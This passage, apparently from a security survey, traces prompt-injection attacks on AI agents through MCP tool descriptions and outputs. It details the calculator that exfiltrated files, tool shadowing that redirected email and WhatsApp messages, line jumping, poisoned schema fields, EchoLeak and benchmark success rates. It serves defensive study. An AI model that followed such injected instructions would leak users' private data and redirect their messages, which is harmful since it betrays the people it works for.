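|---|---|---|---|
| Zhan and colleagues | Benchmark | Part of a tool's output | The agent calls the harmful tool and, for theft, sends the data |
| Debenedetti and colleagues | Benchmark | Part of a tool's output | The simulated accounts show the attacker's goal |
| Nestaas and colleagues (plugin tests) | Attacker, for their own plugin | The description | The model chooses the attacker's plugin |
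| Zhang and colleagues | Attacker, for the attack tools | User's prompt, tool output, memory or system prompt | The agent calls the attacker's tool |
| Wang and colleagues | Attacker, for their own tools | The attacker's tool's output, except in the theft of requests | The tool receives the request, or disrupts the use of other tools |

The two benchmarks dedicated to indirect injection tested only tool outputs. The three studies that let the attacker write tool descriptions used them mainly to get a tool noticed and called. None tested a description that told the model to read private files or to change how it used someone else's tool.

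Counts of the wider literature are less conclusive. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, reviewed 116 papers and found heavy coverage of prompt injection, but only seven peer-reviewed papers on MCP security by April 2026. Chu's categories do not separate tool outputs from tool descriptions, and the search largely excluded vendor advisories and security conference talks.

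### Ranking instructions and marking data

The defences of 2024 also concentrated on retrieved text. One approach was to train a model to rank its sources of instructions and follow the more privileged source when two conflict. Debenedetti and colleagues cite *The Instruction Hierarchy* by Wallace and colleagues (2024) as an example. Zhan and colleagues describe a related design in which a program formats instructions and data separately and a specially trained model tells them apart. They note that most research on such defences had used simple applications rather than agents with tools.

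A tool description's rank would depend on where the application puts it. Agent Security Bench and Anthropic's API both include the list of tools in the system prompt. A model that ranks the system prompt above the user, and the user above tool outputs, would therefore give a description written by a third party more authority than the user. A developer could rank descriptions lower, but the model still has to take some guidance from them to use the tools. The two-channel design has the same problem.

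The other approach was to mark retrieved text as data. AgentDojo's version, adapted from work by Hines and colleagues, puts special symbols around every tool output and uses the system prompt to instruct the model never to obey anything between them. With this defence, GPT-4o completed 56% of its users' tasks under attack, up from 50%. Tool descriptions have no such symbols around them, so the model would treat them as trusted. If they did, a model that took the rule literally would ignore even a sentence explaining when to use the tool.

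Zhang and colleagues did the reverse, putting the markers around the user's request and telling the agent to follow only the text inside them. In principle, that rule made tool descriptions untrusted, but the agent still had to rely on them to choose its tools. The markers reduced the average success rate of attacks through tool outputs only from 28% to 25%.

### MCP arrives

The release of MCP in November 2024, five months after AgentDojo, made it routine for agents to load tool descriptions that their developers had not written. Shaikh and Montaruli found that agent frameworks copy these descriptions into the model's context word for word. They also note that the description field has no machine-readable security information, so a program cannot use it to check whether the author is trustworthy.

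Users get MCP servers through software packages, public registries and configuration files shared by colleagues. Attackers now had an ordinary way to publish a tool and wait for somebody to install it, an attack that Wang and colleagues had to simulate with a collection of APIs. AgentDojo measured how often an assistant followed instructions in a hostile email, but it had no test for a hostile server.

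## Spring 2025: tool descriptions are shown to carry instructions

In April 2025 two security companies, Invariant Labs and Trail of Bits, demonstrated that the operator of a hostile MCP server could take control of an agent through the server's tool descriptions. Research on ChatGPT's plugins in 2023 had identified the risk but not tested whether a description could make a model hand over private data. Invariant Labs called the attack "tool poisoning". Within weeks people were using that name for several mechanisms, which defeat different safeguards.

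### A calculator that collected private files

In Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025), published on 1 April, Luca Beurer-Kellner and Marc Fischer describe an attack on Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. They controlled only an MCP server with a tool that added two numbers. In a separate account of the experiment, Beurer-Kellner explains that the tool's code was harmless. The instructions to the model were in the tool's description.

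Besides the two numbers, the tool accepted a text parameter. The description directed the model to read private files on the user's computer, put their contents in that parameter and distract the user with an explanation of the arithmetic. One file was a key for logging in to other computers, and another held Cursor's MCP settings, which typically include credentials for other servers. When the user asked for a sum, the model followed these directions, and the server received the files' contents in an ordinary tool call.

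Cursor listed the tool for the user without its description. It asked for confirmation before the call, but the dialog showed a simplified version of the call that hid the key even when expanded, so as far as the user could tell, they were approving an addition.

The notification shows that the attack worked but doesn't give the number of attempts. It also names Anthropic, OpenAI and Zapier as susceptible, although both of its experiments used Cursor. Rehberger supplied some of the missing evidence that spring in Embrace The Red's *MCP*, where he used a harmless instruction in a tool's description to influence the answer to a simple sum in Claude Desktop, GitHub Copilot and Cursor.

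Invariant Labs wrote that MCP's security model assumed tool descriptions were trustworthy. The specification in force at the time was more cautious. According to a copy kept by Glama (2025), a directory of MCP servers, implementers were to distrust "descriptions of tool behavior such as annotations" unless they came from a trusted server. Hosts had to obtain consent before calling any tool, and users should understand what a tool does before authorising it. Cursor's dialog obtained consent but gave users little chance to understand what the tool would do.

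The Model Context Protocol specification did not make clear whether "descriptions of tool behavior" included the description field itself, and the current version still does not. It applies its binding rule about untrusted content to annotations, and defines the description only as a "human-readable description of functionality", although Cursor showed it only to the model.

### Email and WhatsApp messages go to the attacker

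In the notification's second experiment, the researchers connected Cursor to a trusted server that could send email and to their own server, which again provided a tool for adding numbers. This time the tool's description falsely stated that the email tool had to send every message to an address the researchers controlled. When the user asked the agent to email a particular person, it sent the message to that address instead. The change was visible only in the call's arguments. Invariant Labs named this attack "tool shadowing".

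A week later, Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025) combined shadowing with a change after approval. The agent had access to the user's WhatsApp account through a trusted server, and to a hostile server whose tool offered a fact of the day. The attack went as follows:

1. When the hostile server first ran, it supplied a harmless description, and the user approved the tool.
2. The next time it started, it supplied a different description, with instructions about WhatsApp's tool for sending messages. The host loaded the new text without asking the user again.
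3. The user asked the agent to send a message. The agent sent it to the attacker's number and attached the user's chat history.

The agent called tools only on the trusted server, so a log of tool calls would not have mentioned the attacker's server. WhatsApp's encryption did not help, because the agent was reading and sending messages on the user's behalf. The researchers added that isolating the hostile server's code would not have helped either, since the attack relied only on the agent following instructions.

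The agent could pass on only the chat history already in its context, and the user still had to confirm the message. The confirmation dialog showed an unfamiliar phone number and what looked like a short greeting. The stolen text was further along the same line, and the user had to scroll sideways to see it.

On 9 April, Invariant Labs added a version that needed no hostile server. An outsider sent the user a WhatsApp message containing the instructions. These reached the agent in the output of the tool that lists chats, and the agent leaked the user's contacts. The original text worked only after the researchers adapted it to the surrounding data. They also found this route slightly harder than using tool descriptions. They suggested that training might lead models to give outputs less authority than descriptions, or that outputs might be less prominent in the context.

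Both versions used Cursor and the same WhatsApp server, so this is an unusually direct comparison of the two routes. But the comparison was informal, and the two attacks used different text to steal different data, so it cannot show which explanation is right or how large the difference is.

### Influence before the first call

On 21 April Trail of Bits described the same weakness and called it "line jumping", because a server can influence the model before the host asks the user for permission to call a tool. By the time the user sees that request, the model may have been following a hostile description for the whole conversation.

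In Trail of Bits' demonstration, a tool supposedly reported on the user's computer. Its description included the false claim that the operating system required an extra command before every ordinary one. The extra command would have given anyone with an account on the machine access to the user's home directory. Claude Desktop and the other applications the company tested followed this instruction when they used other tools.

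Trail of Bits argued that line jumping undermines two of MCP's guarantees. One is that a tool can do harm only when somebody calls it, which is why the protocol asks for consent at that point. The other is that separate connections prevent servers from interfering with one another. Neither safeguard malfunctioned in the demonstration. The hostile server did not need to be called or to contact another server, because the model followed its instructions using tools that the user trusted.

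Trail of Bits had little confidence that the user would refuse the altered command when the other tool tried to run it. Many code editors let people turn confirmation off, and those who leave it on often ask an assistant for help with things they do not know well, so they would struggle to notice an extra command. The company also listed other harms, such as weakening the code a model writes or hiding security alerts from engineers, but its post does not demonstrate them.

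Two days later, Trail of Bits published *How MCP servers can steal your conversation history* (2025). It described an attack in which a tool description had no visible effect until a common phrase appeared in the conversation, then caused the model to send the whole conversation to the attacker's tool. Trail of Bits pointed out that this could continue for weeks or months if the user left the server installed. By contrast, someone who breaks into a database normally gets only the data stored there at the time.

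Trail of Bits thought that an attacker would most likely deliver such a description through the software supply chain, by publishing a hostile server or tampering with an existing project. It acknowledged that this can be slow and risky. The attacker who hid a backdoor in XZ Utils, a widely used compression program, worked on it for nearly two years, and a single observant researcher can ruin such an effort. The company therefore expected skilled attackers to prefer stealing conversations quietly over running commands on the victim's machine, because the commands are easier to detect.

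### Four mechanisms under one name

The new names spread quickly, partly through an article credited to Elena Cross, *The "S" in MCP Stands for Security*. In the Hacker News discussion of the article, Beurer-Kellner pointed out that some of its scenarios came from Invariant Labs, and several readers suspected that an AI had written it. Other writers who took up the term "tool poisoning" used it for attacks that had little in common beyond a hostile tool.

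There are at least four distinct mechanisms. An attacker can put instructions in a tool's description, put them elsewhere in the tool's definition, add them after the tool has been approved, or use one tool's text to affect how the model uses another tool, which is called shadowing. Attackers can combine these mechanisms, as the WhatsApp demonstration did.

| Mechanism | Assumption that fails | Proposed check |
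|---|---|---|
| Instructions in a description | The description is only documentation, and the user knows what it says | Show users the full text and scan it for instructions |
| Instructions in other schema fields | A correctly formatted schema is safe | Scan every field and reject unexpected ones |
| Change after approval | The tool in use is the one the user approved | Record the approved version and warn of any change |
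| Tool shadowing | A server can affect only its own tools | Look for references to other servers' tools and control the flow of data between servers |

Beurer-Kellner traced the problem to applications treating tool descriptions as passive information while the model treats them as instructions. Showing users the full description can help only if all of its text is visible. In a test reported on Embrace The Red, Rehberger wrote part of a description in characters that Claude could read but its interface did not display, so even a careful user who opened the description would have noticed nothing strange.

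**Other schema fields.** Most early discussion covered only the description field. Rehberger had persuaded Claude to print part of its system prompt, and found that the prompt also contained other details of each tool, including parameter names. In *Poison everywhere* (30 May), Kosman (2025), a researcher at the security company CyberArk, tested whether an attacker could use such details. Kosman modified the MCP software library so that a server could insert instructions into different parts of a tool's schema, then observed what Cursor did.

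| Where Kosman put the text | Result in Cursor |
|---|---|
| The field giving a parameter's type | Cursor rejected the tool because the schema was invalid |
| The list of required parameters | The model tried to follow the text, but Cursor rejected the call |
| An extra field that the schema does not define | The model followed the text |
| A parameter's name | The model followed the implied request |

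Cursor's format checks stopped the first attempt and interrupted the second, but Kosman notes that the protocol does not require every client to check so strictly. The last result is the hardest to defend against because a filter that looked for commands would have found none. The schema was valid, the description was harmless, and parameter names are supposed to indicate what the model should enter.

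Kosman's tests show that reviewing only a tool's description is inadequate. They don't support Kosman's broader conclusion that no field was safe, because they covered four places in one application and one of the attempts failed outright.

The same post called attacks through a tool's output "advanced tool poisoning". In one example, a weather tool's code and description are benign, but the outside weather service it calls returns a false error message containing a request for a private file. The agent supplies the file and tries again. The storm reports in the earlier weather example also carried an injection through a tool's output.

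A server can change its tool descriptions after the user has approved them, which security writers call a "rug pull". Invariant Labs compared this to a known problem with software repositories such as the Python Package Index, where somebody can publish a useful package and add harmful code later. MCP makes the change easier to hide, because a server can supply new descriptions without the user installing anything. Beurer-Kellner added on Hacker News that a server could change the descriptions for one chosen user, so a researcher examining the same server might see only the harmless version.

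Invariant Labs' *Introducing MCP-Scan* (2025) announced a partial remedy on 11 April. The scanner detects altered tools by computing a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the text does, a practice called pinning. The hash doesn't show whether a changed description is dangerous, so somebody still has to review it. As first released, MCP-Scan also connected to servers only when the user ran it, so it would have missed a malicious change made and reversed between scans.

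Later changes to the protocol make tool lists more predictable but do not prevent this attack. Model Context Protocol (2026) records that, since July, servers may no longer offer different lists on different connections. They may still change the list over time or vary it by user credentials, and a hostile operator could break the rule anyway.

A host that ignores notices of tool changes is not much safer. A user reported in *MCP*, a thread on Cursor's forum, that Cursor and Claude Code ignored these notices during a session and picked up new tools only after a restart. This delays a hostile description until the next session, which is when the WhatsApp attack took effect anyway.

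In **tool shadowing**, one tool's description changes how the model uses another tool, so the tool that does the damage may be legitimate, correctly described and properly approved. A calculator's description, for example, could determine who receives an email, although the user approved the email tool expecting it to follow only their instructions and its developer's. MCP-Scan looked for this by searching each server's descriptions for references to tools on other servers. Beurer-Kellner also suggested an equivalent of the rules that web browsers use to stop one site from interfering with another. Browsers can enforce those rules in ordinary code, but a host that puts every server's text in one context cannot separate the text that way.

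### The argument over novelty

Willison (2025) responded to the Invariant Labs demonstrations on 9 April in *Model Context Protocol has prompt injection security problems*. He took them seriously, but wrote that the vulnerabilities were "not inherent to the MCP protocol itself". In his view, they arise whenever a model has tools and may read untrusted text. He pointed out that a stranger might be able to exploit the WhatsApp server by sending a message, without using a hostile server. Invariant Labs demonstrated this attack in its update of the same date.

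Willison thought applications could solve the problem of tool descriptions changing after approval by showing people each description and warning them if it changed. He had no general fix for the other problems, more than two and a half years after he had named prompt injection. He advised treating the specification's recommendations on confirmation as requirements.

Rehberger's work supports the view that the weakness is wider than MCP. He produced the same effect in ChatGPT's actions, the feature that replaced plugins, by putting a message in the description of an ordinary web interface. The protocol's maintainers took a similar position in March 2026, writing that a single injected instruction can make an agent with unrestricted power to run commands leak data, wherever its tools come from. They said the difference with MCP is that users can easily combine tools from several servers.

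The security companies did not deny that this was prompt injection, and Invariant Labs called it "a specialized form of indirect prompt injections" in its original notification. Invariant also described a critical vulnerability in MCP and a fundamental flaw that required changes to the protocol, servers and clients. Trail of Bits called line jumping an architectural flaw. For the companies, the important difference from other prompt injections was that the text came from a component the user had installed and approved, and that the host loaded this text before the usual safeguards applied.

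Some programmers thought the risk came entirely from installing an MCP server. In the discussion of *The “S” in MCP Stands for Security*, a commenter called anaisbetts argued that the attacks crossed no privilege boundary, because an MCP server already runs with the user's permissions and can read a private key without tricking a model into doing it. Another commenter, wanderingbort, replied that the server in the scenario ran on somebody else's computer and could reach the user's files only through the agent.

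That reply is a weaker defence of the experiment because, by Beurer-Kellner's own account, the server in it was local. Willison also noted that MCP servers are usually programs on the user's own machine. If such a program has the user's full permissions, its code can already take directly most of what a hostile description could obtain. The objection fails for a remote server or a sandboxed local one, because the operator's code cannot reach the files but the operator's text can still reach an agent that has access to them. When Bogdanp (2025) posted *Poison everywhere* to Hacker News that June, one programmer suggested sandboxing as a trivial fix. Sandboxing stops the server's code from taking the files directly, which is the easier attack, but it does not stop the server's text from instructing the agent to take them.

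In the June discussion, Willison also liked Kosman's example of the misleading parameter name, but thought the research added little to what people already knew about installing hostile tools. "Be careful what you install!" he wrote. A commenter named charleyc objected that this advice did not cover the weather example, in which the installed tool was legitimate and the hostile text came from the service behind it. Another, akoboldfrying, thought remote servers were somewhat worse than ordinary third-party software because users cannot inspect the code or decide when to accept an update.

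These views lead to different priorities for defence. If tool-description injection is a supply-chain problem, the natural response is to check components before use by choosing trusted publishers, reading the whole definition, pinning the approved version and watching for changes. A reviewer making these checks might have caught the hostile calculator, but not the WhatsApp message from a stranger, which did not exist when the user installed the server.

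If malicious tool descriptions are ordinary prompt injection, the priority is to limit what an agent can do after reading untrusted text from any source. Willison asked server developers to consider how much damage a malicious instruction could do, and users to avoid dangerous combinations of tools. Such limits cover both descriptions and outputs, but they are difficult to apply to shadowing. The redirected email used a tool the user wanted the agent to have, for a task the user had requested. A rule allowing the agent to send email would have allowed that message unless it also checked the recipient.

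Telling the model to ignore every outside instruction would not work either. On Hacker News, Beurer-Kellner gave the example of a user who asks an agent to install a software library, which requires the agent to follow the library's installation guide. A commenter, wat10000, replied that the agent should treat the guide as information about how to reach the user's goal, not as a source of new goals. Under the same principle, a description could explain how to use its own tool but could not change how the agent uses other tools. This would not have stopped the attack in the first experiment, because the calculator's description presented the private files as necessary for the tool to work.

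Organisations could treat tool poisoning as both indirect prompt injection and a supply-chain problem, as Microsoft did. *Protecting against indirect prompt injection attacks in MCP* (Microsoft, 2025), published on 28 April, used the older category, indirect prompt injection, in its title. Other Microsoft guidance called tool poisoning a subset of indirect prompt injection but recommended supply-chain security as well as a filter for injected prompts. By June 2026, Microsoft (2026) was classifying poisoned tool metadata under tool misuse and supply-chain vulnerabilities.

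## 2025 and 2026: what has happened outside the laboratory

In the demonstrations of spring 2025, the researchers played both the attacker and the victim. Later reports describe flaws in live products, malicious packages and web pages planted by strangers. These kinds of evidence support different conclusions, though commentators often present them together as evidence of tool poisoning. A demonstration shows that an attack can work, and a patch shows that the product's maker thought the flaw worth fixing. A malicious package on a public registry shows that somebody tried to attack real users, while a confirmed victim shows that an attack caused harm. The route of attack also matters, because a defence against hostile tool descriptions does not stop hostile code.

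| Case | Route | What is known |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub's MCP server, May 2025 | Output of an honest tool | Demonstration on the researchers' own repositories |
| EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot, June 2025 | Email retrieved by the assistant | Patched vulnerability; Microsoft says no customers were affected |
| The postmark-mcp package, September 2025 | Ordinary malicious code | Malicious package in public use; no named victim |
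| Injected web pages, 2025 and 2026 | Text that a browsing tool might return | Real attempts; little evidence of success |
| Microsoft's invoice example, June 2026 | Tool description | Constructed example |

Only the invoice example involves a tool description, and Microsoft constructed it to illustrate the attack.

### Honest tools that return hostile text

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited*, published on 26 May 2025, concerns the official server that connects agents to GitHub, where programmers store and discuss code. Anyone can open an issue, or problem report, on a programmer's public repository. An outsider can therefore use an issue to get text to the programmer's agent, which may also have access to the programmer's private repositories.

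The researchers set up an account with a public repository for a Pac-Man game and several private repositories, then opened an issue containing an injection. When they asked Claude 4 Opus to look at the open issues, it read the injected text, collected information from the private repositories and published it in a proposed change to the game's code, where anyone could read it. The information included the names of private projects, the fictional user's salary and a plan to move to South America.

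Invariant Labs announced a "critical vulnerability" in the GitHub server, but wrote in the same post that the server's code was not at fault and that GitHub could not fix the problem by changing that code. Nobody had tampered with the server or its tool descriptions. The server gives an agent all three parts of Willison's "lethal trifecta": private data, text from strangers and a way to publish.

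Invariant Labs recommended limiting the agent to one repository per session. This would have prevented the leak even if the model had obeyed the injection, although it would also prevent legitimate work across two repositories. Claude Desktop, which was used in the demonstration, asks users to confirm each tool call by default, but the researchers say that many users choose to allow every call and stop watching. The post gives no success rate for the attack.

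In August, GitHub (2025) added a check for credentials in tool calls that involve public repositories. The company explained that text in issues and comments can trick agents into pasting credentials into those calls. The check addresses a serious harm, but it would probably have missed the leak in the demonstration, which exposed a salary rather than a credential.

EchoLeak was a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers employees' questions by retrieving relevant material from their email, files and chats. Ravia (2025) explains in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* that an outsider only had to send an employee an email. If Copilot later retrieved that email while answering a question, the injected text could make Copilot send out sensitive information without the employee clicking on anything. This information could include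 the chat history and any company documents that Copilot had retrieved.

Microsoft's filter for injected prompts missed the email, and its restrictions on links and outside content in Copilot's answers did not keep the data inside the organisation. Ravia, whose team at the security company Aim found the flaw, attributed it to a more general problem he called an "LLM scope violation", in which text from outside the organisation directs the model to use internal information without the user's consent. He believed no administrator's setting could have prevented this.

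Aim reported the problem to Microsoft in January 2025, and Microsoft finished the patch in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. The researchers published their findings on the vulnerability, CVE-2025-32711, in June. Ravia writes that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected. Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users* also reports Microsoft's statement that attackers did not access sensitive user data.

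In *EchoLeak*, a later case study, Reddy and Gujral call it the first "real-world" exploit of its kind in a production system. The attackers were researchers, but the case is still stronger evidence than the GitHub demonstration because the flaw was in a standard commercial product and Microsoft repaired it. Microsoft could repair it because it controlled Copilot's retrieval system, filters and display, whereas GitHub controlled only one of the servers that a user might connect to an agent.

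Ravia also thought that existing threat frameworks were too coarse. He found that EchoLeak fell under three categories in OWASP's list for language-model applications and fitted indirect prompt injection best, but he wanted a narrower category for attacks that use untrusted text to reach private data. He compared this to stack overflows, a type of memory error for which programmers could develop a specific defence once they distinguished it from other buffer overflows.

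### What crawlers have found

Surveys of the web provide evidence of injections written by people other than security researchers. In April 2026, Google published a search of Common Crawl, an archive that adds a snapshot of two to three billion web pages each month. Google first looked for phrases typical of prompt injection. Most matches were harmless, since articles about prompt injection contain the same phrases. Google therefore used its Gemini model to judge the purpose of each passage and then had people review the results.

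Much of what remained was mild. Some site owners hid jokes that would change an assistant's tone, and others wanted assistants to add context to a summary, promote a business or avoid the site. Google found a small number of injections aimed at stealing data, and several meant to make an agent delete the files on its user's computer. It thought the file-deletion example it examined was unlikely to work, and it found few signs that attackers had adopted the more advanced methods that researchers published in 2025.

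The number of injections that Google classed as malicious rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google did not publish the counts, so the increase could amount to only a few pages. The archive it searched leaves out most social media, and the initial search would have missed injections with unusual wording.

*Fooling AI Agents*, published in March by Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, is more alarming. It reports that attackers are "actively" weaponising web-based injection, and describes 22 techniques found in the company's monitoring data. One page, which Unit 42 first reported in December 2025, advertised supposedly military glasses at a fake discount and contained hidden text instructing AI ad-review systems to approve the advertisement.

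Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which this kind of attack fooled an advertising checker in real use. It rates injections by what the attacker wanted because it has little information about which ones succeed. A page containing instructions to destroy data can therefore receive the highest rating even if no agent has followed them. Google and Unit 42 also drew on different collections of pages, which may explain part of the difference in tone. Both found real attempts but did not measure the damage.

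The largest count comes from *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which examined 1.2 billion web addresses and confirmed about 15,300 injections on 11,700 pages, or roughly one affected page for every 100,000 addresses. An agent that visited pages at random would seldom encounter an injection, but an attacker who knows what a particular agent reads can put one there, as in the GitHub demonstration.

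Other security companies have reported similar attempts. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* describes findings that Forcepoint published in the same week as Google's. In July, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that Zscaler had found sites with hidden text intended to make agents send cryptocurrency payments. By October, Barracuda had found phishing emails designed to manipulate both the recipient and the recipient's AI assistant, according to *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026). Criminals were now using the same route as EchoLeak.

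Demonstrations also continued. In *AI agent security*, Constantin (2026) counted four from separate research teams within ten days that July. Their targets included Anthropic's browser agent and an agent's stored memory. In October, Fadilpašić (2026), in *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware*, described an attack that used an AGENTS.md file, which developers write to give coding agents instructions. Such a file resembles a tool description because the agent is supposed to take guidance from it, but the agent reads it from a folder instead of receiving it from a tool's operator.

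There is now good evidence that attackers have opportunities to inject prompts through tool outputs and have tried to do so. Researchers have found a serious flaw in a widely used product, and surveys have found thousands of pages containing injected prompts. None of these reports confirms that a particular person or organisation lost data or money because of an injection.

### A malicious email tool with an honest description

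The postmark-mcp attack, in which real users installed a malicious MCP server, did not use prompt injection, although commentary on tool poisoning often cites it.

Postmark, a service that companies use to send email, had published the code for an official MCP server on GitHub. Somebody copied that code and released it under the same name on npm, the main public registry for JavaScript packages. Koi, the security company that discovered the problem, found that fifteen versions worked normally. The next version, 1.0.16, contained one extra line that sent the package's developer a blind copy of every email. The Hacker News (2025) dates that version to 17 September 2025. Postmark said it had no involvement with the package and had never published its server on npm.

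In this attack, the agent wrote a normal request to send an email, with the right recipient and text, and the package's code then added the extra address. A model that ignored every injected instruction would have sent the same request. The user could have inspected the tool's description and every argument in the call without seeing the hidden recipient.

Other security records also place the problem in the code. Snyk's *Malicious Package Affecting postmark-mcp package, versions >=1.0.16* (2025) lists the package under CWE-506, the standard category for embedded malicious code. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public vulnerability database, says that the package "turned malicious" in version 1.0.16 and stole email through blind copies. Neither record mentions a hostile tool description.

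Koi's own post may have contributed to the confusion. It correctly states that the AI assistant "can't detect that BCC field", but elsewhere suggests that an assistant will follow a tool's instruction to copy messages to a stranger. That would be an injection, which did not occur in this incident.

The case resembles a change after approval, but the same checks would not catch both attacks. Koi reports that nothing else changed in version 1.0.16, so a scanner that compared the tool's descriptions before and after would have found no difference. Staying on a reviewed version of the package would have kept users safe.

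It is hard to tell how much email the developer collected. Koi's "guestimate", as it called it, was 3,000 to 15,000 stolen emails a day. Koi assumed that 20% of the package's 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use, and that these represented 300 organisations each sending 10 to 50 emails a day. The Hacker News, however, put the package's total downloads at 1,643, only slightly more than Koi's figure for a single week. Even that total counts downloads rather than users, and some people may have installed only the earlier, harmless versions.

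Koi did not name a victim or report recovering any stolen messages. Postmark did describe the package as stealing users' emails, though, and any email sent through the altered version would have been exposed. The developer deleted the package from npm after Koi made contact, but this did not remove copies already installed. The case is good evidence of a real attack and probable losses, caused by ordinary code rather than prompt injection.

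Attackers have used MCP's name in other packages too. OSV's *MAL-2026-5481* (2026) describes a package from June that impersonated the official MCP server for PostgreSQL databases. Its install script sent the computer's name to an outside address. OSV's *MAL-2026-6922* (2026) describes a similar package from July that collected usernames, configuration files and the email addresses of people who had worked on the user's code. Both packages ran their hostile code during installation, before an agent could have read a tool description.

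A genuine publisher can also lose control of its package. OSV's *MAL-2025-190909* (2025) lists three compromised versions of the MCP server from Postman, which makes tools for developers. It links them to Shai-Hulud, a campaign that hit many npm packages with no particular connection to AI.

These cases make general counts of malicious tools hard to interpret. Palmer (July 2026) reported in *Cybercriminals Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tools* that the security company ESET had identified a big rise in suspicious and malicious toolsets. The rise could be mostly in tools with harmful code, so it is weak evidence that attackers are writing hostile descriptions.

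### Microsoft's invoice example

On 30 June 2026, Microsoft's incident response team published guidance on poisoned MCP tools. Its main example is an invented finance department. The team investigates attacks on companies, so a real case from its own work would have been important evidence.

The department has an agent that helps analysts handle invoices. It connects to a list of approved suppliers, an email account and an outside service that checks bank details. A manager has approved the outside service, but nobody has reviewed its security. The attack then has four stages:

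1. A developer changes the description of the outside service's tool. The tool's name and the summary shown to users stay the same, but the description now tells the agent to collect recent unpaid invoices.
2. The agent starts using the new description, because the company's settings do not require anyone to approve the change.
3. An analyst asks an ordinary question about a supplier. The agent gathers the invoices and includes a summary of them in its request to the outside service.
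4. The service returns a normal answer and passes the financial information to the attacker.

Each action looks legitimate on its own. The analyst is allowed to see the invoices, and the company has approved the service that receives the request. Microsoft warns that a default configuration may produce no alert.

Microsoft writes that the example reflects techniques "observed in 2026 against a growing range of enterprise agents". This is the most direct public statement that attackers have used hostile descriptions against companies, but the post offers no evidence for it and gives no dates, logs or numbers of attacks. Microsoft does not say whether "observed" refers to successful thefts, failed attempts or tests by security staff.

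The post ends by saying that Microsoft "is not disclosing details of any specific affected organization". That could mean at least one organization was affected, or it could be a standard disclaimer. The Hacker News read the invoice example as an illustration of the pattern rather than a report about a named victim. Microsoft may well have better evidence that it cannot publish, but outsiders cannot use its statement to estimate how common the attack is.

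Microsoft's guidance recommends that companies treat a tool description like a system prompt, because changing either can redirect the agent. It also advises them to keep a list of approved publishers, enable only the tools an agent needs and review every change to the description of an important tool. Microsoft also suggests scanning descriptions for commands that do not belong in documentation, though the dispute over ChatGPT's plugins showed that it can be hard to tell which commands those are.

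Other recommendations can work even if nobody recognises the description as hostile. A company can inspect the data in outgoing tool calls, block sensitive records and require a person to approve actions such as sharing financial information. It can also give each agent its own identity and look for unusual behaviour, such as a request with new parameters. In the invoice example, inspecting the outgoing call could stop the theft even after the agent has obeyed the description. Microsoft matches its own products to each stage of the attack but does not report testing them against the attack.

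### Why evidence about descriptions is scarce

There appears to be no public account of a confirmed loss caused by a tool description. The evidence that this route works comes from experiments, such as Invariant Labs' calculator and WhatsApp demonstrations, and the main claim that attackers have used it is Microsoft's sentence about 2026. The other routes, which include injected web pages, phishing emails and malicious packages, are better documented.

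Part of the difference comes from what investigators can see. Google chose to study the public web because it is easy to observe, and anyone can repeat the search on the same archive. A remote MCP server sends its descriptions only to the clients that connect to it. A survey of public registries could examine the descriptions available at the time but miss text that an operator sends to only one target.

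A successful attack might also leave little trace in the victim's tool-call log, as the WhatsApp demonstration showed. In Microsoft's example, the log would contain a request to an approved tool, made during ordinary work.

Attackers may also have had little reason to use descriptions so far. Someone who persuades a user to install a local package can steal data with a line of code, as the postmark-mcp developer did, without relying on a model to follow instructions. A remote or sandboxed server removes that advantage, so companies that move to remote servers may face fewer attacks through code and more through descriptions. To investigate an attack through a description, they would need a record of the descriptions their agents had read, since the server's operator could restore the harmless version before anyone looked.

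## 2025 and 2026: measuring how often agents obey injected text

Public reports of attacks are little help in estimating how often a hostile tool description works. The available rates come from benchmarks, in which researchers plant the text themselves and count the successful attacks. From August 2025, several teams published MCP benchmarks in which the attacker writes the tool description, which InjecAgent and AgentDojo had not allowed. Other researchers kept testing tool outputs, in more realistic settings than before. Published success rates range from 0% to 100%, partly because the teams tested different models and applications and partly because they defined success differently.

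### Hostile descriptions among real tools

Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *MCPTox*, took 353 tools from 45 working MCP servers and added hostile ones. Each test gives a model the full list of tools from one real server, one hostile tool and an ordinary user request. The researchers record which tool the model tries to call and with what arguments. They count an attack as successful when the model calls one of the server's legitimate tools to carry out the instructions in the hostile tool's description. As in Invariant Labs' WhatsApp demonstration, the hostile tool never has to run. The paper reports 1,348 test cases, although its breakdown by type adds up to 1,497.

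Attacks succeeded 36.5% of the time on average across 20 agents, with some models counted twice, once with reasoning on and once with it off. OpenAI's o1-mini had the highest rate, at 72.8%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet was near the average, at 34.3%. Tool descriptions that altered a detail of a call the user wanted, such as the recipient of an email, succeeded most often, at 46.7%. Those that added an action during an unrelated request succeeded 26.7% of the time. Wang and colleagues suggest that an altered detail is harder for the model to notice because the call still matches what the user asked for.

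The models hardly ever recognised an attack. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused most often, in fewer than 3% of cases. When an attack failed, the model had usually ignored the hostile description. In 18.9% of failed attacks, it had called the hostile tool directly. The benchmark counts these as failures because a direct call is easier to notice, but outside a benchmark such a call could still be a serious breach.

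The researchers also report that more capable models are often more vulnerable because they are better at following instructions, but their results only partly support this. Turning on reasoning raised the rate from 23.7% to 58.5% for Qwen3-32b, an open-weight model from Alibaba, and also raised it for the other three sizes of Qwen3. The rate did not rise steadily with model size. With reasoning on, it was 41.8% for the smallest of the four models, 27.1% for the next, 58.5% for the third and 50.6% for the largest.

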